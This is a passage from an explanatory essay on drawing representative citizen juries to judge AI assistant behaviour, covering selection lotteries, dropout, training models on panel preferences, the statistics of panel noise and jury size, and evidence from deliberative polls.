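LEXIMIN controls each person's chance of selection but not which people serve together. One LEXIMIN lottery in the example uses only five panels: Ana–Bea and Amir–Bo with probability 1/4 each, Ana–Ben and Amir–Ben with 1/8 each, and Dev–Eve with 1/4. Everyone has the right chance of selection, but Ana and Bo can never serve together. Giving each of the six panels with Ana or Amir a probability of 1/8 would keep the individual chances the same and allow Ana and Bo to serve together.

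*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) developed algorithms that spread the probability over as many panels as possible. The paper tested them on 86 real selections, hiding one attribute's quotas at a time to see how often the panels met them anyway. For many attributes, no panel on LEXIMIN's short list met the hidden quotas. Spreading out the probability while aiming to give each person the same chance of selection as LEXIMIN avoided most of these failures, and a typical panel contained about 10% more distinct combinations of features. But the computation finished in time for only 48 of the selections.

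Drawing uniformly from all valid panels worked for 78 of them, but it is less fair to individuals. In the example, it would cut Dev's and Eve's chances to 1/7. In the real data, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

Jurors influence one another, so if a developer draws many juries from one pool and the same few combinations of people recur, a predictor trained on them may learn those groups' particular dynamics.

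Volunteers may also lie about themselves. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is vulnerable because it raises low selection chances without limiting high ones, so someone who claims a scarce feature can come close to a guaranteed seat. Minimising the highest chance instead often leaves many people with no chance. Anyone who wanted to influence a widely used AI would have a reason to misreport their politics, and organisers can't easily check their answers.

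### Jurors who don't turn up

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting, and some of the people selected drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out more often. A jury on eviction notices would therefore tend to lose the members with the most experience of eviction.

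Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will be missing. Some select a duplicate panel and pay it to attend the first day. The 2025 method estimates each panelist's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, simulates 300 sets of dropouts, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were correct, half as many alternates as panelists worked as well as choosing replacements from the entire pool after the dropouts. The method did less well on the real dropouts from three US assemblies. In two of them, a version that assumed the same dropout chance for everyone performed best, which suggests the individual estimates were poor.

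That method also has no lottery, since it picks the best set of alternates. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) instead gives a method for selecting a panel that should stay balanced after people drop out, even if they drop out together because of bad weather or a lost email. The organiser sets a minimum and maximum for every volunteer's chance of selection. Narrower limits make the final panel less balanced, roughly in proportion.

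### Training a model on a sortition panel

Sana and colleagues applied LEXIMIN to AI training in their February 2026 study. Their raters came from the dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models and scored the models' answers. Of the crowdworkers, 1,394 had usable comparisons. The panel had 145 members because no larger one could keep every category within 10% of its share of US adults.

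The study used the panel in two ways. "Hard panel" training drew one panel from the LEXIMIN lottery and used only its members' comparisons. "Soft panel" training kept all the raters but weighted each by their probability of selection, $\pi_i$. If $\ell_i$ is the model's average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $k$ is the panel size, and $\lambda(P)$ is again the probability of drawing panel $P$, then

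$$\sum_{P} \lambda(P) \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \ell_i}{k} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i \, \ell_i}{k}$$

The left side is the hard panel's loss averaged over all panels the lottery might draw, and the right side is the soft panel's loss. They are equal because rater $i$ appears on a fraction $\pi_i$ of panels.

Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared models trained on the hard and soft panels with a model trained on the full pool of raters, unweighted, a model trained on the dataset's own representative US sample, and the base model without this training. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 publicly chosen principles and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, giving 15,000 rankings. At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's model had a 61.8% win rate against the full pool's model,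 and the soft panel's model had a 52.0% win rate. The order was the same at all three sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew with size.

| Training data (8 billion parameters) | Raters | Comparisons | Passes over the data | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
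| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |

Representation probably explains less of the hard panel's lead over the full pool than the 61.8% suggests. The equation implies that the hard and soft panels have the same objective on average, yet the hard panel's lead was six times the soft panel's. Something other than the demographic weights must explain most of that difference. The cause could be chance, because the study drew only one panel. The confidence interval of 60.2 to 63.4% covers variation in the rankings but not in which 145 people were drawn.

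Repetition might also explain the ranking. Every model received the same number of training updates, so models with less data saw each comparison more often, and these models also ranked higher. Repetition might help a base model that is still learning to hold a conversation, whoever the raters were. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel and US-sample models with fewer updates, to match how far the other models' parameters had moved, and the ranking did not change. But the hard-panel model still made about 12 passes over its data. Training on 145 raters drawn purely at random, with the same number of updates, would have been a better control.

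The US sample's result is also hard to explain by representation. The hard panel had only 56 members from the dataset's US group and 27 from its UK group, yet it beat the all-American sample 57.6% of the time on principles written by Americans. The soft panel's small lead over the full pool could come from its weights or from giving raters equal influence before applying them, since the full pool gave more influence to people who had made more comparisons.

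GPT-5.2's repeated rankings were mostly consistent, but no Americans checked whether they agreed with those rankings. The experiment tests only the lottery used to select the panel, because the panel never deliberated.

Kirk and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of people matters. They simulated groups of 100 raters picking their favourite model, then measured how well it suited everyone else. Among Americans, all-male groups picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups. All-white groups picked models with slightly better average ratings across the population, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer couldn't see from the average alone.

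### Views that quotas don't capture

Two tenants of the same age and education can disagree completely about whether an assistant should question their landlord, so a panel that matches the population's demographics may not match its opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They repeatedly drew panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's concern about climate change with the whole group's. When panels were drawn at random, about 3.8 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the group. Quotas on seven demographic attributes left this number at 3.8, and adding party affiliation reduced it only to 3.6. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

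The respondents seemed to care about this too. When they chose which of two hypothetical panelists would represent them better, shared politics and shared climate concern mattered more than any demographic match. One wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background".

Organisers can respond by asking volunteers for their views and setting quotas on the answers. That works for an assembly on one topic if a good survey shows how the population divides. A developer with thousands of cases can't do this for each one, but could set quotas on a few broad attitudes, such as how far software should defer to its user. Demographic quotas are still useful where background shapes judgment. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on why people label text differently, reports that identity matters most on socially charged tasks and often explains little of the disagreement on others.

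A panel can also misrepresent combinations of features. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right share of women and the right share of young people may still have too few young women. Organisers can add quotas for some combinations but not all, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). Seven features with four values each already make 16,384 combinations.

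Holding many panels helps represent small groups. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how permanent assemblies can do this over successive panels when no single panel has room for every group. A group that makes up 1% of the population would average 0.4 seats on a panel of 40, but 20 seats over 50 panels. A jury predictor needs many panels anyway, and if it trains on individual votes, it can learn from those 20 people, although most of the 50 panels would still reach their verdicts without anyone from the group.

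### People who are never in the room

Quotas can't correct for differences within a group between people who accept an invitation and people who decline. Suppose 2% of non-graduates accept, and 70% of those would approve of the eviction notice, compared with 50% of those who decline. The true approval rate among non-graduates is then 50.4%, but about 70% of the non-graduates on the panel would approve. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* estimates how likely different kinds of people are to volunteer and adjusts the lottery to even out everyone's overall chance of serving. This can correct only for recorded features, and it can't bring in people who would never accept.

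AI companies' current raters are volunteers too, usually recruited without quotas. Paying panelists and covering their travel also brings in some people who would otherwise stay away. So a sortition panel can improve on current practice, even though it represents the views of people who decline less well than it appears to.

Other people are never invited. If the tenant facing eviction is a recent immigrant with children, the whole family could be left out. Drawing names from an electoral roll excludes most non-citizens, though organisers can avoid this by using a register of residents. Children are excluded in practice, since Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults and Sana and colleagues set their quotas to match the adult population. Older children could have panels of their own, but younger children and people not yet born need others to speak for them.

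Jurors can consider people who aren't on the panel, because they judge whether an action is acceptable rather than vote for their own interests. A juror without children can object to evicting a family just before a holiday, and the briefing can describe what happens to the family. But the jurors decide how much weight to give people who are absent, and a predictor trained on their verdicts will copy that weighting.

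The developer must also decide which country's public to consult. Kirk and colleagues found that one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because rankings based on small groups varied a lot. A worldwide lottery for 100 seats would give about 18 to people in India, 17 to people in China and 4 to Americans. Choosing between a world panel and a US panel could therefore decide a contested case before anyone deliberates.

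For the eviction notice, a national panel seems reasonable because the landlord, the tenant and the law are all in one country, and an assistant can have different defaults in different countries. A national panel doesn't work for questions like whether an AI should help with risky biological research, since an accident could harm people in countries with no seats on the panel. A worldwide panel would represent them, but its members would have to deliberate across many languages, which PRISM avoided by recruiting only English speakers.

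## How panel size affects the verdict

A panel drawn perfectly from the right population can still reach the wrong verdict by chance. Suppose 55% of all adults would find it acceptable for the assistant to send the eviction notice without comment if they all heard the evidence and discussed it as a jury does. This share is the population approval rate. A jury of twelve could still include eight people from the other 45%. Panel noise is the variation between verdicts caused only by which people the lottery drew and how the organisers grouped them.

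### Jurors who vote independently

If jurors don't influence one another, the number who approve follows the binomial distribution. With $n$ jurors and an approval rate of $p$, the probability that exactly $k$ approve is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each of twelve jurors independently approves with probability $p = 0.55$, there is a 53% chance that a majority approves, a 21% chance of a six–six tie, and a 26% chance that a majority votes against. Two such juries hearing the same case would produce opposite majorities 27% of the time.

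| Population approval rate | 12 jurors: for / tie / against | 101 jurors: for | 501 jurors: for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% / 21% / 26% | 84% | 99% |
| 70% | 88% / 8% / 4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% / under 0.1% / under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So twelve people are plenty when nine in ten adults agree, and far too few when the public is closely divided. The share of jurors who approve typically misses the true rate by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which at 55% is 14 percentage points for twelve jurors, 5 for 101 and 2 for 501. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many people. A panel needs about 270 members to have a 95% chance of finding the right majority at 55%, and about 6,800 at 51%. (Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same arithmetic, but it concerns whether majorities find a correct answer, not whether they match the public.)

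Noise matters most when a case's approval rate is near the threshold. Under a two-thirds rule, 30% of twelve-person juries would pass the 55% case, which should fail, and 28% would reject a case with 70% approval, which should pass.

Under a simple majority rule, a tie counts as not approving, so a jury of twelve finds the notice acceptable 53% of the time, while a jury of eleven would do so 63% of the time. The difference comes from ties, which all count against approval and can't occur with an odd number of jurors.

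Quotas reduce panel noise only slightly. Suppose tenants make up 40% of adults and approve at 40%, while everyone else approves at 65%, for an overall rate of 55%. Fixing the share of tenants on the panel at 40% removes the noise from having too many or too few of them, but people within each group still disagree. The quota therefore reduces noise only as much as making the panel 6% larger. A quota on a relevant attitude would help more, as with climate concern.

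### What discussion does to the arithmetic

Jurors who talk to each other don't vote independently. A persuasive landlord, or someone who remembers a fact from the briefing that the others missed, can win over several members of a group, while another group drawn from the same population may have no such person. Members of a group also share a moderator and hear the same stories. Even if the lottery assigned people to groups at random, so that their opinions were unrelated at the start, their final votes will tend to resemble those of others in their group.

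Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. Let each vote have variance $v = p(1-p)$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the final votes of two people in the same group. The total of $m$ votes in a group then has a variance of $mv$ from the individual votes plus $m(m-1)\rho v$ from the pairs. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's approval share:

$$\frac{v}{m}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

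The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which discussion multiplies the variance. The panel's effective size is the number of people on it divided by the design effect. This is the number of independent voters who would produce the same variance.

Suppose 500 people discuss the eviction notice in fifty groups of ten, with $\rho = 0.1$. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so the effective size is $500 / 1.9$, or about 263. If 55% of the population approves, the chance that a majority of the panel approves falls from about 99% to about 95%.

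Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the groups' leanings vary around 55% with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A twelve-person jury would have an effective size of only 5.7. Under one common model, in which the groups' leanings follow a beta distribution, the chance of a majority against the notice rises from 26% to about 33%.

How people are grouped therefore matters as much as how many there are. If $\rho$ stayed at 0.1, a single group of any size could never count as more than $1/\rho = 10$ independent voters. In practice the correlation would probably fall in a very large group, since most members hardly interact. Splitting the 500 people into groups of five gives an effective size of 357 if $\rho$ is still 0.1, but one forceful person may sway everyone in a small group, which would raise $\rho$.

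Requiring consensus reduces the number of independent answers the most. If every group of ten had to vote unanimously, $\rho$ would be 1 and the 500 people would supply only 50 independent answers. A developer who wants to know the population approval rate should let people discuss the case and then vote privately.

### Six jurors or twelve

Most of the research on panel size comes from criminal and civil trials. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed criminal juries of six. It reasoned that twelve was a historical accident and that a jury of six would work as well. The Court cited several "experiments" as showing no discernible difference in verdicts between the two sizes.

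*Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reviews the six sources, none of which systematically compared the verdicts of six-person and twelve-person juries. One relied on a judge's impression of trials with five jurors, and another repeated someone else's speculation. A third reported on 43 civil cases in Massachusetts, for which the author had asked a court clerk and three lawyers whether the smaller juries seemed different. The fourth summarised the third, the fifth announced a future test, and the sixth discussed how much money small juries would save. The brief argues for one side in a lawsuit, but readers can check most of its statistical argument with a calculator.

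If 10% of the population belongs to a minority, 72% of randomly drawn twelve-person juries include at least one member of it, compared with 47% of six-person juries. The same percentages apply to an opinion held by 10% of the population. In 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25% of the people called for jury service were Black, 2.1% of the twelve-person juries and 28.1% of the six-person juries had no Black member. Random sampling would have produced about 3% and 18%, so the six-person juries had no Black member even more often than chance predicts.

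Jury size also affects whether a dissenter has an ally. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed that two people resist a majority much better than one person does, almost regardless of the majority's size. The Court cited this research but assumed the opposite, that one dissenter facing five people is in the same position as two facing ten because the proportions are equal. A view held by 10% of the population has at least two supporters on 34% of twelve-person juries but on only 11% of six-person juries. A dissenter on a small jury is therefore more likely to be alone and give way, which raises $\rho$.

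Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, pooled 17 studies covering 2,061 juries and some 15,000 jurors. Calabresi and colleagues cite it and other reviews for the finding that twelve-person juries deliberate longer, raise more issues and recall the evidence more accurately than smaller ones. The main advantage of smaller juries was that their members shared the speaking time more evenly.

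Comparing average verdicts can hide the effect of size. Six-person and twelve-person juries drawn from the same community should award the same damages on average, but the smaller juries' awards will vary more. By one estimate in the brief, over two thirds of twelve-person juries come close to the award the whole community would have chosen, compared with half of six-person juries, and the smaller juries are four times as likely to make an extreme award. Saks (1996), in *Smaller the Jury, the Greater the Unpredictability*, made the same criticism of the Court's reasoning. This matters for testing a jury predictor because two sizes of jury can have equal approval rates over a thousand cases and still differ greatly in how often they would repeat a verdict.

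The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978). A jury of five had convicted the manager of an Atlanta cinema of showing an obscene film, and the justices unanimously held that five jurors were too few. Justice Blackmun reviewed the new research and concluded that it raised substantial doubt about panels "smaller than six". But most of those studies compared six jurors with twelve, and, according to *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, no available research had compared five with six. Justice Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere", though he conceded that the distinction between five and six was hard to justify.

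Statistics can't set a minimum jury size, because noise falls smoothly as juries grow. At a 55% approval rate, the chance that a jury's majority matches the population's is 59% with five jurors and 61% with seven. Courts and AI developers both have to choose how much unpredictability to tolerate. Bloomberg Law's *Justices to Consider If Criminal Cases Require 12-Person Jury* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider overruling *Williams*, in the case of a man whom a six-person Florida jury had convicted of practising chiropractic medicine without a licence.

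Criminal juries decide whether something happened, not whether it is acceptable. The findings about representation still apply directly to juries that judge AI, because they depend only on sampling. The findings about memory and discussion probably apply in part. For example, a twelve-person jury judging AI with a written briefing has less to remember than a trial jury without notes.

### Putting one question to several juries

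The direct way to measure panel noise is to give many juries the same case. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) did this in *Deliberating about Dollars* with more than 500 mock juries, which decided how severely to punish defendants in civil lawsuits. When jurors expressed punishment as a sum of money, discussion tended to raise the amount. *Deliberating about Dollars* calls this a severity shift and attributes it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

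Using more juries would not remove a severity shift, since every jury moves in the same direction. Whether such systematic effects of deliberation improve people's judgments is a separate question from noise. But the study also found that discussion made dollar awards more erratic. Differences between six-person juries remained large, so a defendant's penalty depended heavily on which jury heard the case.

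When jurors rated severity on a bounded scale, by contrast, discussion made lenient groups more lenient and severe groups more severe. This can make $\rho$ positive even when the lottery forms the groups. For an AI jury, it suggests using a bounded scale, such as the 1-to-10 acceptability rating, and collecting ratings before and after discussion. If the groups' averages are further apart afterwards, the discussion has probably added noise.

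Organisers rarely put the same question to more than one real mini-public. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) describes an exception, in which three Scottish citizens' juries considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms. The juries in Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy had 15, 14 and 18 members, and each met on two Saturdays between October 2013 and February 2014. All three agreed on a list of principles, according to ClimateXChange's *Citizens’ juries on wind farm development in Scotland*.

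That suggests small, divided groups can finish such a task, but it provides little evidence about panel noise. The question "What should be the key principles?" invites a list, and two juries could produce similar lists and still disagree about a particular wind farm. The jurors also came from three different places, so differences between their answers could reflect local circumstances as well as chance. Escobar (2015) notes that the 47 jurors were diverse as a group but that each jury was less diverse.

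A developer could run a cleaner test by drawing ten twelve-person juries from one pool and giving them all the same briefing on the eviction notice. If the jurors' votes were independent and the approval rate was 55%, the ten juries' approval shares would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If votes within a jury had a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, it would be about 21 points. Ten juries on one case would give only a rough estimate of $\rho$, but repeating the test on several cases would improve it. The developer could then use the estimate to judge how much to trust the other verdicts.

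### How large a random committee must be

So far we have counted how often a panel gets the majority wrong, but a mistake displeases more people when the majority is larger. If 55% of people approve of sending the notice silently, wrongly forbidding it displeases 55 people in 100 instead of 45. If 90% approve, it displeases 90 instead of 10.

Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, measure how bad a decision is by the number of people who disagree with it. In the 55% case, with a coin toss to settle ties, twelve independent jurors choose wrongly 37% of the time, so on average 48.7 people in 100 disagree with the verdict, 8% more than the minimum of 45. The excess falls to about 3.5% with 101 jurors and 0.3% with 501.

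Their main theorem covers every possible division of opinion and any number of yes-or-no questions. If a committee of $k$ randomly chosen people decides each question by majority vote, then

$$\frac{\text{expected disagreement}}{\text{minimum possible disagreement}} \le 1 + \frac{3.64}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Letting one randomly chosen person decide can almost double the disagreement. With three people, the worst case is 32% above the minimum. The formula is very cautious for large committees, allowing an excess of 36% for 101 people when a normal approximation puts the true worst case near 4%. It is still useful for showing that the excess shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the committee size, since the paper also proves that the worst-case excess cannot shrink faster.

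A large committee does worst when people are closely but not evenly divided. In an exact tie, both verdicts displease equally many people, so it doesn't matter which one the committee picks. When the division is lopsided, the committee almost always sides with the majority. In a close division, it may side with the minority instead, and that verdict can displease enough additional people to matter.

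This makes small juries look better than they do from the 53% figure alone, but only if everyone's disagreement counts equally. If the objectors feel much more strongly than the approvers, as in the earlier table of twelve ratings, a noisy verdict on a near-tie may still do harm.

Meir and colleagues also ask how large the committee should be if each vote costs money. The expected harm from noise is proportional to $N/\sqrt{k}$, where $N$ is the number of people affected and $k$ is the size of the committee, and the cost of voting is proportional to $k$. The committee size that minimizes the total grows as $N^{2/3}$, so a decision that affects a thousand times as many people needs a committee a hundred times as large. A developer could apply this result by using how often a situation arises as $N$. The assistant's default for awkward emails, which it may use millions of times a day, would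 then need a much larger panel than its default for eviction notices.

An AI jury system has thousands of questions, so one vote per juror is a safer default than giving more votes to jurors who resemble many people outside the panel. The paper shows that such weighting works very well for a single question or a handful. With an unlimited number of questions, it can leave disagreement at least 12.5% above the minimum no matter how large the panel is, because a few people with typical views on most subjects may end up deciding every question.

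Yes-or-no questions don't let a jury choose among the assistant's four ways of handling the notice. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, treat people and options as points in a space, where each person prefers the options closest to them. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its members. To keep the expected total distance for the whole population within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best possible, a randomly drawn panel needs a size on the order of

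$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the number of options. The size of the population does not appear, so by this standard a panel for India need not be larger than one for Iceland. Adding options is also cheap, because their number appears only inside the logarithm. The constants in the proof would require about 10,800 people for four options and a 10% margin, which is far more than practice is likely to need. Going from four options to eight raises that by only 8%, while halving the margin to 5% more than quadruples it.

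A uniform lottery that is guaranteed to do well on average could still, with tiny probability, fill every seat from a small fringe. Caragiannis and colleagues studied an alternative called Fair Greedy Capture, which repeatedly finds a cluster of similar people that makes up one seat's share of the population and draws one person from it. Everyone keeps the same chance of selection, and for panels of three or more, no possible panel can do worse than 127 times the minimum total distance. This limit is weak, but the uniform lottery has no fixed limit. In tests on two sets of survey data, Fair Greedy Capture also did better on average. However, it requires information about who resembles whom, and demographic similarity is a poor guide to people's opinions on many questions.

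*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to panels that choose from a continuous range. In one setting, a panel divides a budget among several projects, and the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. So a jury choosing among four ready-made replies can be much smaller than one asked to set levels for twenty of an assistant's traits, such as bluntness, caution and deference. The paper also covers panels that fail to find the best option even for their own members. In the budget setting, that error carries over to the population, and adding jurors doesn't remove it.

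All three papers take people's preferences as given, so their guarantees don't account for jurors persuading each other. Using the effective size instead of the number of jurors is a reasonable rough correction.

### Many small juries or a few large ones

A developer collecting verdicts for a predictor has to choose between more cases and more jurors per case. If each vote comes from one juror who has heard and discussed one case, a budget for 12,000 votes could pay for 12 jurors on each of 1,000 cases, or 600 jurors on each of 20.

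If the developer wanted to settle the 20 cases, the large juries would clearly be better. But the predictor has to learn about cases that no jury has seen. The simplest version of that task is to estimate the average approval rate for one kind of case, such as lawful but harsh messages. Let the true approval rates of such cases vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, let $C$ be the number of cases and $m$ the number of jurors on each, and let $D$ be the design effect. Writing $\bar{v}$ for the average of $p(1-p)$ over the cases, the variance of the estimate is

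$$\frac{\sigma^2}{C} + \frac{\bar{v}\,D}{C\,m}$$

The budget fixes the total number of votes, which is the denominator of the second term. Spreading those votes over more cases therefore always shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Twelve votes on a single case are noisy, but the noise averages out over similar cases. A developer who has studied only 20 harsh messages may have chosen 20 unusual ones, and adding jurors can't correct that.

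Here are three ways to use the 12,000 votes, assuming $\sigma$ is 15 points, people discuss cases in groups of twelve, and $\rho = 0.1$. In the third column, a tie counts as half right.

| Cases | Jurors per case | Chance of the right majority on a 55% case | Typical error in the average approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 60% | 0.8 points |
| 125 | 96 | 75% | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 600 | 96% | 3.4 points |

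The small juries give the worst verdicts on individual cases but tell us the most about the whole class. Besides the average, a real predictor has to learn how approval changes with the timing of the notice, the size of the debt or the presence of children, so it needs cases in which these features vary. This is another reason to prefer small juries on more cases, although the calculation can't replace an experiment.

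The advantage shrinks when each case has a large fixed cost. Somebody has to write and check the briefing and find experts, whether twelve people read it or 600. If preparing a case costs $F$ and each juror's vote costs $c$, the best number of jurors per case is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c} \cdot \frac{\bar{v}\,D}{\sigma^2}}$$

If preparing each case costs $2,000 and each vote costs $50, this comes to 29 jurors under the assumptions above, or two to three groups of twelve. If AI systems wrote most of the briefings, as Leike suggests, and preparation cost only $200, it would come to nine jurors.

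Convening a panel is expensive, so the developer will want each one to judge as many cases as possible. But if a panel happens to include too many people who dislike AI that expresses opinions, all of its verdicts will be skewed in the same direction. A hundred cases judged by one panel therefore provide less information than a hundred cases spread over ten panels, even if the total number of votes is the same. If one panel must hear many cases, the organisers can at least reshuffle its discussion groups between cases.

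Large juries are still worth paying for on some cases, because the developer needs a few accurate verdicts to test the predictor against and some decisions are important enough to settle individually. To save money, the developer can start every case with twelve jurors and add more only if the vote is seven–five or closer. If jurors vote independently, 58% of cases with a 55% approval rate would go to a larger panel, compared with 0.4% of cases with a 90% approval rate. The developer should fix this rule in advance, because adding jurors until the preferred side leads would bias the verdict.

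### Forecasting a probability

Panel noise also determines what the predictor should output. Suppose it answers only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". For the eviction notice, with a 55% approval rate and twelve independent jurors, "acceptable" is the better answer, and it would be right 53% of the time. Even a predictor that knew the population's views perfectly could do no better, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the random selection of jurors. Anyone who didn't know how noisy the juries were would take the 47% error rate as a sign of a bad predictor.

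A single answer also hides the difference between this notice and one that 90% of people would accept, because both are labeled "acceptable". An agent trained on those answers would have no reason to treat the contested action more carefully than the uncontroversial one.

Suppose instead that the predictor outputs a probability $q$ that the jury will approve, and the developer scores it by the squared difference between $q$ and the result, counting approval as 1 and anything else as 0. For the eviction notice, always answering 1 gives an average penalty of 0.47. Answering 0.53, the actual probability of approval, gives 0.25, the lowest possible. Training on this score rewards the predictor for reporting how uncertain the verdict is.

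Predicting the population approval rate is more useful still, because the developer can then calculate the chance of each verdict. If the estimated rate is 55%, the developer can calculate that independent panels of 12, 101 and 501 people would approve 53%, 84% and 99% of the time, adjust those figures for the design effect, and do the same for a two-thirds rule. A predictor trained only on the verdicts of twelve-person juries learns how juries of that size behave, including their noise, so the developer would have to retrain it if the panel size changed.

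A predicted approval rate of 50% can mean that the public is evenly divided or that the predictor's training data contained no similar case. The predictor can show which is more likely by giving a range with its estimate, such as 47 to 53% for a divided public or 10 to 90% for an unfamiliar case. Asking a real jury of twelve would tell the developer a great deal when the range is wide but almost nothing when it is narrow.

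## What deliberative polls show about informed judgment

Juries are worth their cost only if people's answers change after they hear the evidence and discuss it. Otherwise the developer could train the predictor on ordinary surveys, which are much cheaper. Deliberative polls test whether answers change by asking the same people the same questions before and after deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Governments sometimes act on the results, as South Korea's did in 2017 when it decided to finish building two nuclear reactors.

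### From the first survey to the last

A well-documented example is America in One Room, which brought voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

1. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew a random sample of registered voters and surveyed them before they had seen any information. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
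2. The organisers wrote a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked it.
3. The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides and kept their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
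5. Before going home, the participants answered the same questionnaire in private. They never voted by show of hands or tried to reach a consensus.
6. A control group of 844 voters answered both questionnaires over the same period, without the briefing or the discussions.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people had already answered the questions once. The estimated effect is the participants' change minus the control group's change. For example, the warmth rating that Democrats in Dallas gave Republicans rose by 13.1 points over the weekend, while the rating from Democrats in the control group fell by 0.7, so the estimated effect is 13.8 points.

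A jury on AI behaviour would copy nearly all of this and add a fixed rule that turns the private ballots into a verdict. It would also have to decide how long to spend on each case. In Dallas, participants spent 90 minutes in small groups and 90 minutes with experts on each of the five subject areas, or about 19 minutes for each of the 47 proposals. At that pace, a weekend would cover about fifty cases like the eviction notice. But the groups could concentrate on the proposals they found most relevant, according to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), so some proposals probably got much less time.

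The comparison with the control group is not quite a fair experiment, because participants had to agree to travel and the control group didn't. NORC divided the voters at random, but only 526 of the 2,741 potential participants who answered the first survey went to Dallas, and 523 finished. Subtracting the control group's change removes any fixed difference between the groups, but people who will give up a weekend for politics may also be readier to change their minds.

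### How far opinions moved

On at least five of the 47 proposals, the participants' average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, from support to opposition. Participedia gives the figures:

| Proposal | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous version of Medicare | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Cover public college tuition for students who can't afford it | 5.4 | 4.7 |
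| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 5.1 | 2.5 |

If a jury had decided these questions by mean rating, with 5 as the threshold, the weekend would have reversed all five verdicts. A predictor that had perfectly learned people's first answers would have gotten all five final verdicts wrong. It would have done well on other proposals, where opinion moved little. Support for letting everyone buy a public plan like Medicare began at 7.1 and did not change significantly, and support for the Paris climate agreement rose only from 6.7 to 7.1.

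The changes also brought the two parties closer together. Fishkin and colleagues counted a proposal as extremely polarised if at least 15% of each party chose opposite ends of the scale and majorities of the two parties were on opposite sides. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that qualified. In 19 of those cases, the movement was statistically significant or both parties ended on the same side. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where the initial gap was smaller.

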